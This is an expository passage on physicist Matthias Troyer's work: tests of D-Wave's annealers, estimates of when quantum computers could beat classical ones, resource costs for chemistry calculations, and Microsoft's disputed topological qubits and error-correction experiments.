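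Troyer told Russell (2021), in *ISC Keynote*, that Microsoft had developed "quantum-inspired" optimization methods for classical computers from the idea of quantum annealing. His colleagues worked with a university in Cleveland to use one of these methods to design pulse sequences for magnetic resonance imaging, which produced scans of the same quality in a third of the time.

### D-Wave's response and later claims

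A D-Wave researcher co-wrote *Best-case performance of quantum annealers on native spin-glass benchmarks* (2015). The team accepted that the tests had found no clear speedup. They calculated how often random errors on the chip would change which solution was best, and predicted that larger machines would need either error correction or much less noise.

Harder problems did not help D-Wave, although the earlier test problems may have been too easy to reveal an advantage. *Seeking Quantum Speedup Through Spin Glasses* (2015) confirmed that problems with ±1 couplings are considerably easier than other kinds. The D-Wave Two failed every time on at least half of the hardest problems, while simulated annealing still solved the typical one some of the time.

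Stronger claims for D-Wave's machines came in 2025. Munoz-Bauza and Lidar, Troyer's collaborator on the original tests, reported that a newer machine scaled better than a leading classical method when approximate solutions were good enough. King and colleagues at D-Wave claimed in *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation* that the company's annealers had simulated magnet dynamics that no supercomputer could. Tindall and colleagues soon reproduced some of these results classically, as did Mauron and Carleo, Troyer's former co-author. D-Wave replied that the classical simulations did not cover its hardest cases. Neither 2025 claim contradicts the 2014 result, which was about exact solutions to optimization problems on an older machine.

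### Why a quadratic speedup is too small

A universal quantum computer can run any quantum algorithm, and for some of these a speedup is proven in theory. Grover's algorithm, for example, searches N possibilities in about √N steps, a quadratic speedup. Many proposed applications, including drug design and protein folding, rely on this speedup.

In *Disentangling Hype from Practicality*, Hoefler, Häner and Troyer (2023) asked how long a quantum computer would have to run before it overtook a classical one. They imagined a quantum computer that had 10,000 logical qubits, each encoded in many physical qubits to protect it from errors, and took 10 microseconds per operation. They compared it with a single classical chip that manufacturers could already make, with as many transistors as an Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

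Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes the quantum computer 200 steps, or 2 milliseconds, and uses about 470 logical qubits. The computer has room for 21 multipliers, so it can do 10,500 multiplications per second. The classical chip can do 550 trillion, about 52 billion times as many.

The quantum computer makes up for this by evaluating the function that describes the problem fewer times. With a quadratic speedup, it needs N evaluations where the classical chip needs N². If each evaluation takes M operations, and one operation takes a time t_q on the quantum computer and t_c on the chip, the total times are

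T_q = N × M × t_q and T_c = N² × M × t_c

They are equal when N = t_q/t_c, which is about 5.2 × 10¹⁰. Even if each evaluation were a single multiplication, the quantum computer would take about five million seconds, or 58 days, to draw level. A function with a thousand multiplications would take about 160 years. Hoefler and colleagues set a limit of a million seconds, just under twelve days, for a practical calculation. Larger speedups fit into that time easily:

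| Speedup | Evaluations to break even | Time at one operation each | Operations allowed per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 52 billion | 58 days | 0.2 |
| Cubic | 230,000 | 22 seconds | 45,800 |
| Quartic | 3,700 | 0.4 seconds | 2.8 million |

Most of the assumptions favour the quantum computer. The calculation does not count additions, lets any two qubits interact directly, and uses a single classical chip for comparison, although a real competitor would use many. One assumption, that the classical chip can do all the operations of an evaluation in parallel, favours the chip. If the operations have to run one after another, the chip loses much of its advantage, though Hoefler and colleagues argue that this is rare in practice.

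Reading in data is another obstacle. If every qubit takes in one bit per operation, 10,000 qubits read 10,000 bits every 10 microseconds, or one gigabit per second. The classical chip reads 10,000 times faster. A terabyte would take the quantum computer more than two hours and the chip less than a second. A classical program that needs only one pass through the data would finish almost as soon as it had read them. This rules out searching ordinary databases, and it cancels even exponential speedups for large systems of linear equations if the computer has to load the equations from memory.

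The remaining candidates are problems that involve little data and offer an exponential speedup. Codebreaking with Shor's algorithm is one, but Troyer noted in his slides that people can switch to encryption that resists it. Hoefler and colleagues considered chemistry and materials science the most promising.

### What a useful chemistry calculation would cost

Troyer had already worked on a chemical example, the enzyme nitrogenase, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia at room temperature. Fertilizer factories need high temperatures and pressures to do this. Nobody knew how the enzyme's active site, a cluster of iron, molybdenum and sulphur called FeMoco, does it. To find out, chemists would need very accurate energies for many possible intermediate steps.

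Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues (2016), in *Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers*, estimated the resources needed to compute one such energy by phase estimation. A quantum state of energy E picks up a phase proportional to E as it evolves, so the computer simulates this evolution and measures the phase. For a model with 54 electrons in 54 orbitals, the calculation would need only 111 logical qubits but about 10¹⁵ T gates, a type of operation that takes substantial resources to protect from errors. At 10 nanoseconds each, the T gates would take 130 days.

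With one error per thousand physical operations, the machine would need 180 million physical qubits, about 99% of them in separate "factories" that prepare the special states for the T gates. The estimate also assumes that a good starting state is available and excludes the resources needed to prepare it.

In Beverland, Murali and colleagues (2022), *Assessing requirements to scale to practical quantum advantage*, Troyer and other researchers, mostly at Microsoft, compared three applications on different hardware. The chemistry example was a ruthenium catalyst that could help to turn carbon dioxide into useful products. These are their estimates for qubits with one error per 10,000 operations:

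| Application | Logical qubits | Fast hardware (50–100 nanoseconds per operation) | Slow hardware (100 microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics of a magnet with 100 spins | 230 | 110,000 physical qubits, 7 seconds | 110,000 physical qubits, 2.8 hours |
| Energy of the catalyst | 2,740 | 1.9 million, 1 month | 1.6 million, 130 years |
| Factoring a 2,048-bit number | 25,481 | 8.7 million, 18 hours | 8.6 million, 3 years |

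Beverland and colleagues concluded that useful machines need qubits that are fast, small and easy to control in large numbers. Only two designs, neither yet built, seemed to meet all their requirements. One was Microsoft's own topological qubit, so the company had an interest in the conclusion. Later work has weakened the case against slower hardware. *Achieving Utility-Scale Applications through Full Stack Co-Design of Fault Tolerant Quantum Computers* (2025) estimates that machines using trapped ions or neutral atoms could solve another carbon dioxide problem in a day or less with 758,000 to 1.8 million physical qubits, whereas the best classical method took seven days.

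Better algorithms have further reduced the resources needed for the nitrogenase calculation. According to *Efficient algorithms for quantum chemistry on modular quantum processors* (2025), it now takes about 340 million T gates, though with 1,137 logical qubits instead of 111. In *Ground-state energy estimation compiled on cat qubits*, Kroell, Jacinto and colleagues (2026) estimated that a machine with 6,808 physical qubits could do it in under a day. They used cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main types of error, and allowed an energy error ten times larger than the target in Reiher and colleagues' stricter calculation. Their figure also requires the suppressed errors to occur only about once in 10¹⁶ operations. If those errors occurred once in 10¹¹ operations, the machine would need about 12,000 qubits.

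As Kroell and colleagues report, other researchers showed in 2019 that classical computers could handle the original 54-orbital model. In 2026 a classical calculation also reached roughly the required accuracy for a larger, 76-orbital model, though without a formal bound on its error. Kroell and colleagues therefore no longer use the enzyme as an example of quantum advantage, only to compare quantum designs. By Troyer's own standard, the best-known example of a useful quantum calculation has failed, at least in these two models. Other molecules may still be too hard for classical computers, but simulating them probably requires large quantum computers. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) forecasts that broad practical advantage, including in chemistry, will take 10⁹ to 10¹² operations. In *Quantum Advantage in Resource Estimation* (2025), Simon wrote that the field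 still lacked useful applications for the next generation of machines.

### The forecasts of 2015

MIRI's introduction to the January 2015 interview wrongly describes Troyer as known for leading the research team of the D-Wave One. He led outside tests of the machine. He designed the experiments with John Martinis and Daniel Lidar, and two other researchers ran them in California. He was not entirely disinterested, since he was already consulting for Microsoft, which had its own quantum programme and paid for his initial planning of the tests. However, the first study was favourable to D-Wave, and a D-Wave researcher later accepted the second study's negative result.

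Muehlhauser asked how likely it was that an uncontroversial quantum computer with 500 qubits would exist within 20 years. Troyer was "very confident" that it would. He thought the hardest step was making one stable logical qubit out of hundreds or thousands of physical ones, and he expected this within five to ten years, between 2020 and 2025. He expected scaling up to 500 to take less than another ten years.

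The first forecast was roughly right. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024), Google's quantum team stored a logical qubit in 101 physical qubits. It lasted 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit, and each increase in the size of the code cut the error rate by about half. But the logical qubit still had an error rate of about 0.14% per correction cycle and lasted less than a third of a millisecond. Beverland and colleagues' chemistry and factoring examples need error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower per step, so it was still far too error-prone to run them.

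In November 2015 Troyer told Ulmer that quantum devices would outperform supercomputers on specific physics problems within five years, and on some applications of wider interest within twenty years (by 2035). Google made the first claim that a quantum device had outperformed a supercomputer in 2019, but on an artificial sampling task rather than a physics problem.

Muehlhauser also asked about quantum computing's effect on AI. Troyer expected quantum machine learning to be most useful for data from quantum experiments. With classical data, a quantum algorithm still has to read all of it, so its running time grows at least in proportion to the amount of data. Many machine learning problems already have efficient classical algorithms, and he thought researchers would need better ideas than speeding them up on quantum hardware.

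## Work at Microsoft since 2017

Microsoft first tried to hire Troyer in 2004, while starting a quantum computing programme at the University of California, Santa Barbara. He declined because he saw no reason to leave a strong group and one of the best tenured positions in the world. One of his postdocs did join, and Troyer became a consultant to the programme. The consulting led him to the questions about applications that he took up in 2011. In 2016 the company made him an offer that he told Physics Today he couldn't refuse.

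The New York Times reported the move, and the European Commission complained that American companies were poaching Europe's quantum talent. Troyer replied that he was taking opportunities he did not have in Europe. Colleagues warned him against giving up tenure for a company that could fire him, and one called him a traitor who would never be able to return. But five university presidents asked him to call them first if he ever wanted an academic job again. Troyer calculated that at Microsoft's salary, a multiple of his academic one, he would match his lifetime income as a professor within four or five years. He was 48, so the multiple was about four if he expected to retire at 65.

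According to CUI: Advanced Imaging of Matter, Troyer became a part-time Principal Researcher at Microsoft in 2017, then gave up his ETH chair in summer 2019 and became a Distinguished Scientist. By September 2025 he held his present titles, Technical Fellow and Corporate Vice President.

Troyer found industry less different from academia than he had expected. He compares industry to big science, such as the experiments at CERN, where members of a large team have less freedom to choose their work. The larger change came when Microsoft began building hardware and his research team became a product team. When something fails, the team now looks for something that works instead of studying every detail of the failure.

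### What he is responsible for

Troyer leads system architecture, applications and software. Chetan Nayak, also a Technical Fellow and Corporate Vice President, leads quantum hardware, including the topological qubits. Jason Zander, an executive vice president, leads the whole quantum team. Troyer did not co-author the technical paper on Majorana 2, Microsoft's latest chip, or the company's 2026 reply to critics in *Nature*. Bela Bauer, first author on the ALPS release 2.0 paper, co-authored both.

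Troyer's documented work at Microsoft is mostly about what a quantum computer must be able to do and how to organise one. Besides the resource estimates, he co-wrote a 2021 paper with Häner, Steiger and Hoefler on QMPI, an interface for programs that run across several quantum computers. He also presents a video series on applications, architecture and resource estimation, which Microsoft still featured on its quantum home page in late November 2026. In June 2026 he signed a company article with both his current titles, and in September he signed a paper as a member of Microsoft Quantum, so he was almost certainly still in the post at the end of the year.

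Microsoft is developing its own topological qubit and also supplies software and error correction for quantum computers that other companies build.

### How a topological qubit should work

Ordinary qubits make errors that the computer has to correct. Microsoft hopes that topological qubits, which are protected by the physical state of their material, will make far fewer. The design in *Roadmap to fault tolerant quantum computation using topological qubit arrays* (2025) starts with two parallel semiconductor wires, each a few thousandths of a millimetre long and in contact with a superconductor. At very low temperatures and in a strong magnetic field, each wire should enter a topological phase, in which a state called a Majorana zero mode forms at each end. The two ends jointly store the wire's parity, which is whether it holds an even or an odd number of electrons. Neither end holds this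 information alone, so a disturbance at one end should not change it.

A superconducting link joins the two wires into an H shape, and this structure, called a tetron, is one qubit. The computer operates on it through measurements. To measure Z, it connects a quantum dot, a tiny pool of electrons, to both ends of one wire, and to measure X, it connects a dot to one end of each wire. The parity affects how easily charge moves between the dot and the wires, which a microwave signal can detect.

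Two Z measurements in a row should agree, whereas an X measurement after a Z measurement should give either result with equal probability. A working qubit must pass both tests. If the X and Z measurements were the same, repeated results would agree perfectly, but the device would store only an ordinary bit.

Errors come mainly from stray electrons, which enter a wire and flip its parity, and from overlap between the Majorana modes, which gives the two parities slightly different energies. In theory, a larger energy gap and longer wires suppress these errors exponentially. The T gates, which use most of the resources in chemistry calculations, do not have this protection. The roadmap starts with one tetron, followed by two, then eight that can detect errors, and finally an array of 27 × 13 tetrons with two error-corrected logical qubits.

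### From Majorana 1 to Majorana 2

Microsoft (2025) announced Majorana 1 on 19 February 2025 as the first processor with topological qubits, and said that its design could scale to a million qubits on one chip. Majorana 2, which followed in June 2026, uses lead instead of aluminium as the superconductor. Breaking up the electron pairs that carry the current takes about four times as much energy in lead, so fewer pairs break and there should be fewer stray electrons to flip the parity.

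In *20 Second Parity Lifetime in an InAs-Pb Tetron Device*, Aghaee, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested this on one wire of one tetron. They recorded 324 intervals between parity flips and measured an average lifetime of 22 seconds, compared with 1 to 12 milliseconds in the aluminium devices. In *Majorana 2*, Nayak described the new qubits as 1,000 times more reliable and said that Microsoft now aimed to deliver a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it had planned. He credited AI with making this progress possible, but Microsoft also reported that the materials research began long before AI agents existed and that the team used the agents to help manage the manufacturing.

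The 22 seconds refer only to the Z measurement. An operation takes about a microsecond, so a tetron could perform about 20 million operations before a stray electron flipped its parity. In an aluminium tetron, however, the X value lasted only about 10 microseconds, or ten operations, and the shorter lifetime limits the qubit. Aghaee and colleagues expect the X lifetime to be more than ten times longer with lead, but left that measurement for later.

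Even the 10 microseconds may be too favourable. Laubscher, Sau and Das Sarma (2026) calculated in *Measurement-induced enhancement of the X-parity lifetime in a Majorana tetron* that the readout itself can stabilise the qubit. Connecting the quantum dot creates an energy difference between the two X states, and the electrical noise in these devices is mostly too slow to supply the energy to move the qubit between them. When the dot is disconnected, the energy difference disappears and slow noise can scramble the X value. In their model, an X value that survives for microseconds during readout can have a coherence time of only tens of nanoseconds when the qubit is idle. This assumes fairly disordered wires, and whether Microsoft's wires are that disordered is an open question.

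### Is there a topological qubit at all?

Laubscher and colleagues assume that the Majorana modes exist, which other physicists doubt. In a disordered wire, ordinary electron states can produce similar signals. Howlett (2026) recalled in *Microsoft's upgraded Majorana quantum computing chip fizzles with physicists* that Microsoft-backed researchers retracted an earlier *Nature* paper in 2021 after outside experts pointed out that imperfections in the material could explain its data.

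In June 2026 *Nature* published a formal criticism of the paper that had accompanied Majorana 1. A topological phase requires an energy gap, a range of energies in which the wire has no states apart from the Majorana modes. In *On the robustness of topological gap detection via transport*, Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, examined the measurements of electrical current that Microsoft had used to choose the settings for its parity experiment. He found many low-energy states and no clear gap. For one device, Microsoft's test procedure detected a gap with one setting of the contacts but not with another. Legg also found errors in the code. After he corrected them, more regions of one device passed the test, some of them larger than the one Microsoft had used. If the interpretation were right, the parity signal should also have appeared in those regions, but nobody had looked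 for it there.

Microsoft's team replied that they had used the procedure only to find promising settings. Their evidence was the parity signal, which rose and fell regularly with the magnetic flux through the measurement loop. Without a gap, many states would contribute to the signal and blur this pattern. The signal also disappeared when they cut the loop or reduced the magnetic field. They accepted one of the coding errors but said it changed the estimated gap very little at more than 96% of the points, and that the region they had used still passed. They noted that Legg had offered no alternative model that reproduced the signal.

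These checks are good evidence that the signal depends on the loop, and Legg's data do not explain this dependence. But the checks do not establish that the states are well-separated Majorana modes. Microsoft's team wrote that its measurements "strongly indicate a topological origin", and described other explanations as very strongly constrained, but did not say they were ruled out. Laubscher and colleagues cite predictions that overlapping Majorana modes in disordered wires can produce similar signals. Such modes would lack the protection that makes a topological qubit attractive. The published experiments therefore do not settle whether Microsoft has one.

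Sergey Frolov, a physicist at the University of Pittsburgh, was harsher. He told Howlett (2026), in *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, that the paper had no scientific value and probably needed to be retracted. Nayak answered, "We stand by our results and our roadmap." He pointed out that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had moved Microsoft into the final phase of its programme for evaluating quantum computers after examining public and confidential results.

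DARPA's testers can now examine the hardware directly. In *Our new collaboration with Maryland will accelerate scalable quantum computing* (2025), Microsoft promised to put one of its first prototype topological computers in a new laboratory near the University of Maryland, where DARPA would have easy access to it. When the centre opened in September 2026, Microsoft said it was providing qubits built on Majorana 2 for independent testing there. Publishing the results could do more to settle the dispute than further analysis of the 2025 data.

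Troyer has taken little public part in it. The article he signed in June 2026 mentions the topological qubits only as one of three kinds of hardware that the company's platform supports.

### The platform for other companies' machines

The partner machines use trapped ions or neutral atoms, so they do not depend on Majorana modes. Microsoft contributes the error-correcting codes and the software that runs them. According to Ars Technica's *Microsoft lays out its path to useful quantum computing* (2025), Microsoft chose one set of codes to suit several kinds of partner hardware but not its own qubits. The company estimated that these codes could reduce an error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million.

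The best-known results come from Quantinuum's trapped-ion machines. In *Microsoft's application of error correction to trapped-ion qubits published in Nature*, Troyer reported that the teams had reduced the error rate for preparing an entangled pair of qubits from about 0.8% to 0.001%, an 800-fold improvement. Other tests showed smaller improvements, down to 11-fold. In *From research to product engineering*, Paetznick and Reichardt explain that the experiments used two codes, one that stores two logical qubits in 12 physical ones and another that stores up to six in 16. They describe the experiments as "hand-built", with every circuit tailored to the machine.

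In his article, Troyer also mentions an earlier chemistry calculation that combined logical qubits, AI and conventional supercomputing to estimate the energy of a catalyst. The calculation tested the method but did not show a quantum advantage, because the project had 12 logical qubits and a laptop can easily store the 4,096 numbers that describe them.

GeekWire reported that Microsoft and Atom Computing, which builds computers from neutral ytterbium atoms, had earlier entangled 24 logical qubits made from 256 physical ones. The two companies are now building Magne, a machine with 50 logical qubits and more than 1,200 physical ones, for QuNorth in Copenhagen. QuNorth is a joint venture of Denmark's state investment fund and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. Paetznick and Reichardt expect the machine to start running in early 2027 and to let customers use logical qubits without handling the error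 correction.

### Defining a scalable logical qubit

Many groups have announced logical qubits, but some of their experiments include only part of what a long calculation needs. Troyer, Nayak and Martinis (2026) proposed a stricter definition of a logical qubit that September in *Scalable logical qubits*. John Martinis, who designed the D-Wave tests with Troyer, now works at the hardware company Qolab.

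Their goal is utility scale, the point at which a quantum computation is worth more than it costs to run. They expect the simplest useful applications to need at least 100 logical qubits with error rates of about 10⁻¹⁰, and the most demanding ones to need more than 1,000 with error rates of 10⁻¹⁵ or lower. The rates must be this low because the calculations are so long. A calculation of a billion operations, each with an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰, would fail about one time in ten. At the Quantinuum experiment's error rate of 0.001%, the same calculation would contain about 10,000 errors.

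A scalable logical qubit has to meet four conditions:

1. Repeated error correction protects it throughout the computation.
2. It supports every kind of logical operation, and the control system identifies errors fast enough for later steps to depend on earlier measurements.
3. It belongs to a family of codes in which adding physical qubits reduces the error rate predictably.
4. There is a credible way to run hundreds or thousands of such qubits without making each one worse.

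Part of the fourth condition is that N logical qubits with an error rate ε should need at most N × log(1/ε) physical qubits, up to a constant factor. Lowering the error rate from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵ should then take at most 1.5 times as many physical qubits. Read literally, this excludes the surface code, which Google used in 2024 and Microsoft plans to use for the logical qubits in its own roadmap. The surface code arranges its qubits in a square, and its error rate falls exponentially with the square's width. The number of qubits grows with the width squared, so the same improvement takes about 2.25 times as many. Troyer and colleagues probably did not mean to exclude it, since they count surface-code experiments as progress towards their goal.

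They recommend judging machines on reliability, scale, capability and performance together, because improving one can worsen another. For example, a team with a fixed number of physical qubits can make many mediocre logical qubits or a few good ones. A more accurate method of identifying errors may be too slow to keep up with the computer. Capability means the range of operations a machine can perform, from storing a state to running any program. Performance at first means speed, and eventually the cost of a reliable result.

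Some experimenters improve their results by discarding every run in which they detect an error. This works for short calculations but is impractical for long ones. If each operation has a probability p of causing a detectable error, a run of n operations avoids such errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it takes about exp(pn) attempts to get one good run. With p = 0.001, a thousand operations take about three attempts, ten thousand take 22,000, and a hundred thousand take more than 10⁴³. The sign problem also grows exponentially, and faster hardware helps little with either. Troyer and colleagues still see a use for discarding runs in small subroutines, such as preparing the special states for T gates.

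The Quantinuum experiments that Troyer announced in June meet only part of this definition:

| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeated error correction | Shown, with an error rate per round 51 times lower than a physical baseline |
| All operations, with errors identified in real time | Not shown; Troyer lists real-time decoding and feed-forward control as future work |
| Error rate that falls as the code grows | Not shown; the team used two codes of fixed size |
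| Hundreds or thousands of logical qubits | Up to 12 |

The published title also refers to "correction and detection", which suggests that the team obtained some of the improvement by discarding runs. Google's 2024 experiment did better on the third condition but stored only one logical qubit. Magne's 50 logical qubits would be half the minimum for a useful application. If Magne reached the error rate of one in a million that Microsoft estimated for its codes in 2025, that rate would still be 10,000 times too high. The topological programme has no logical qubit yet.

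### Quantum data for AI models of materials

Troyer told Physics Today in 2025 that he expected one of the greatest benefits of quantum computing to come from combining it with AI. AI models already predict the properties of materials much faster than simulations can, which lets researchers screen many more candidates. But the models' accuracy is limited by their training data, much of which comes from approximate classical simulations. Troyer wants quantum computers to supply more accurate data, so that generative AI can design materials. He thought the big impact was "perhaps five years out", or around 2030.

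This plan avoids the difficulty he described in 2015, because the quantum computer would produce the data instead of having to load it. But it would have to produce a lot. He and his co-authors estimated in 2022 that calculating one catalyst energy would take a month, and at that rate one machine would add twelve examples a year to the training set. To add a thousand a year, it would have to finish each calculation in under nine hours. The data would also be worth producing only for materials that classical methods cannot already handle accurately, and it is no longer clear that nitrogenase, the example he helped make famous, is one of them.
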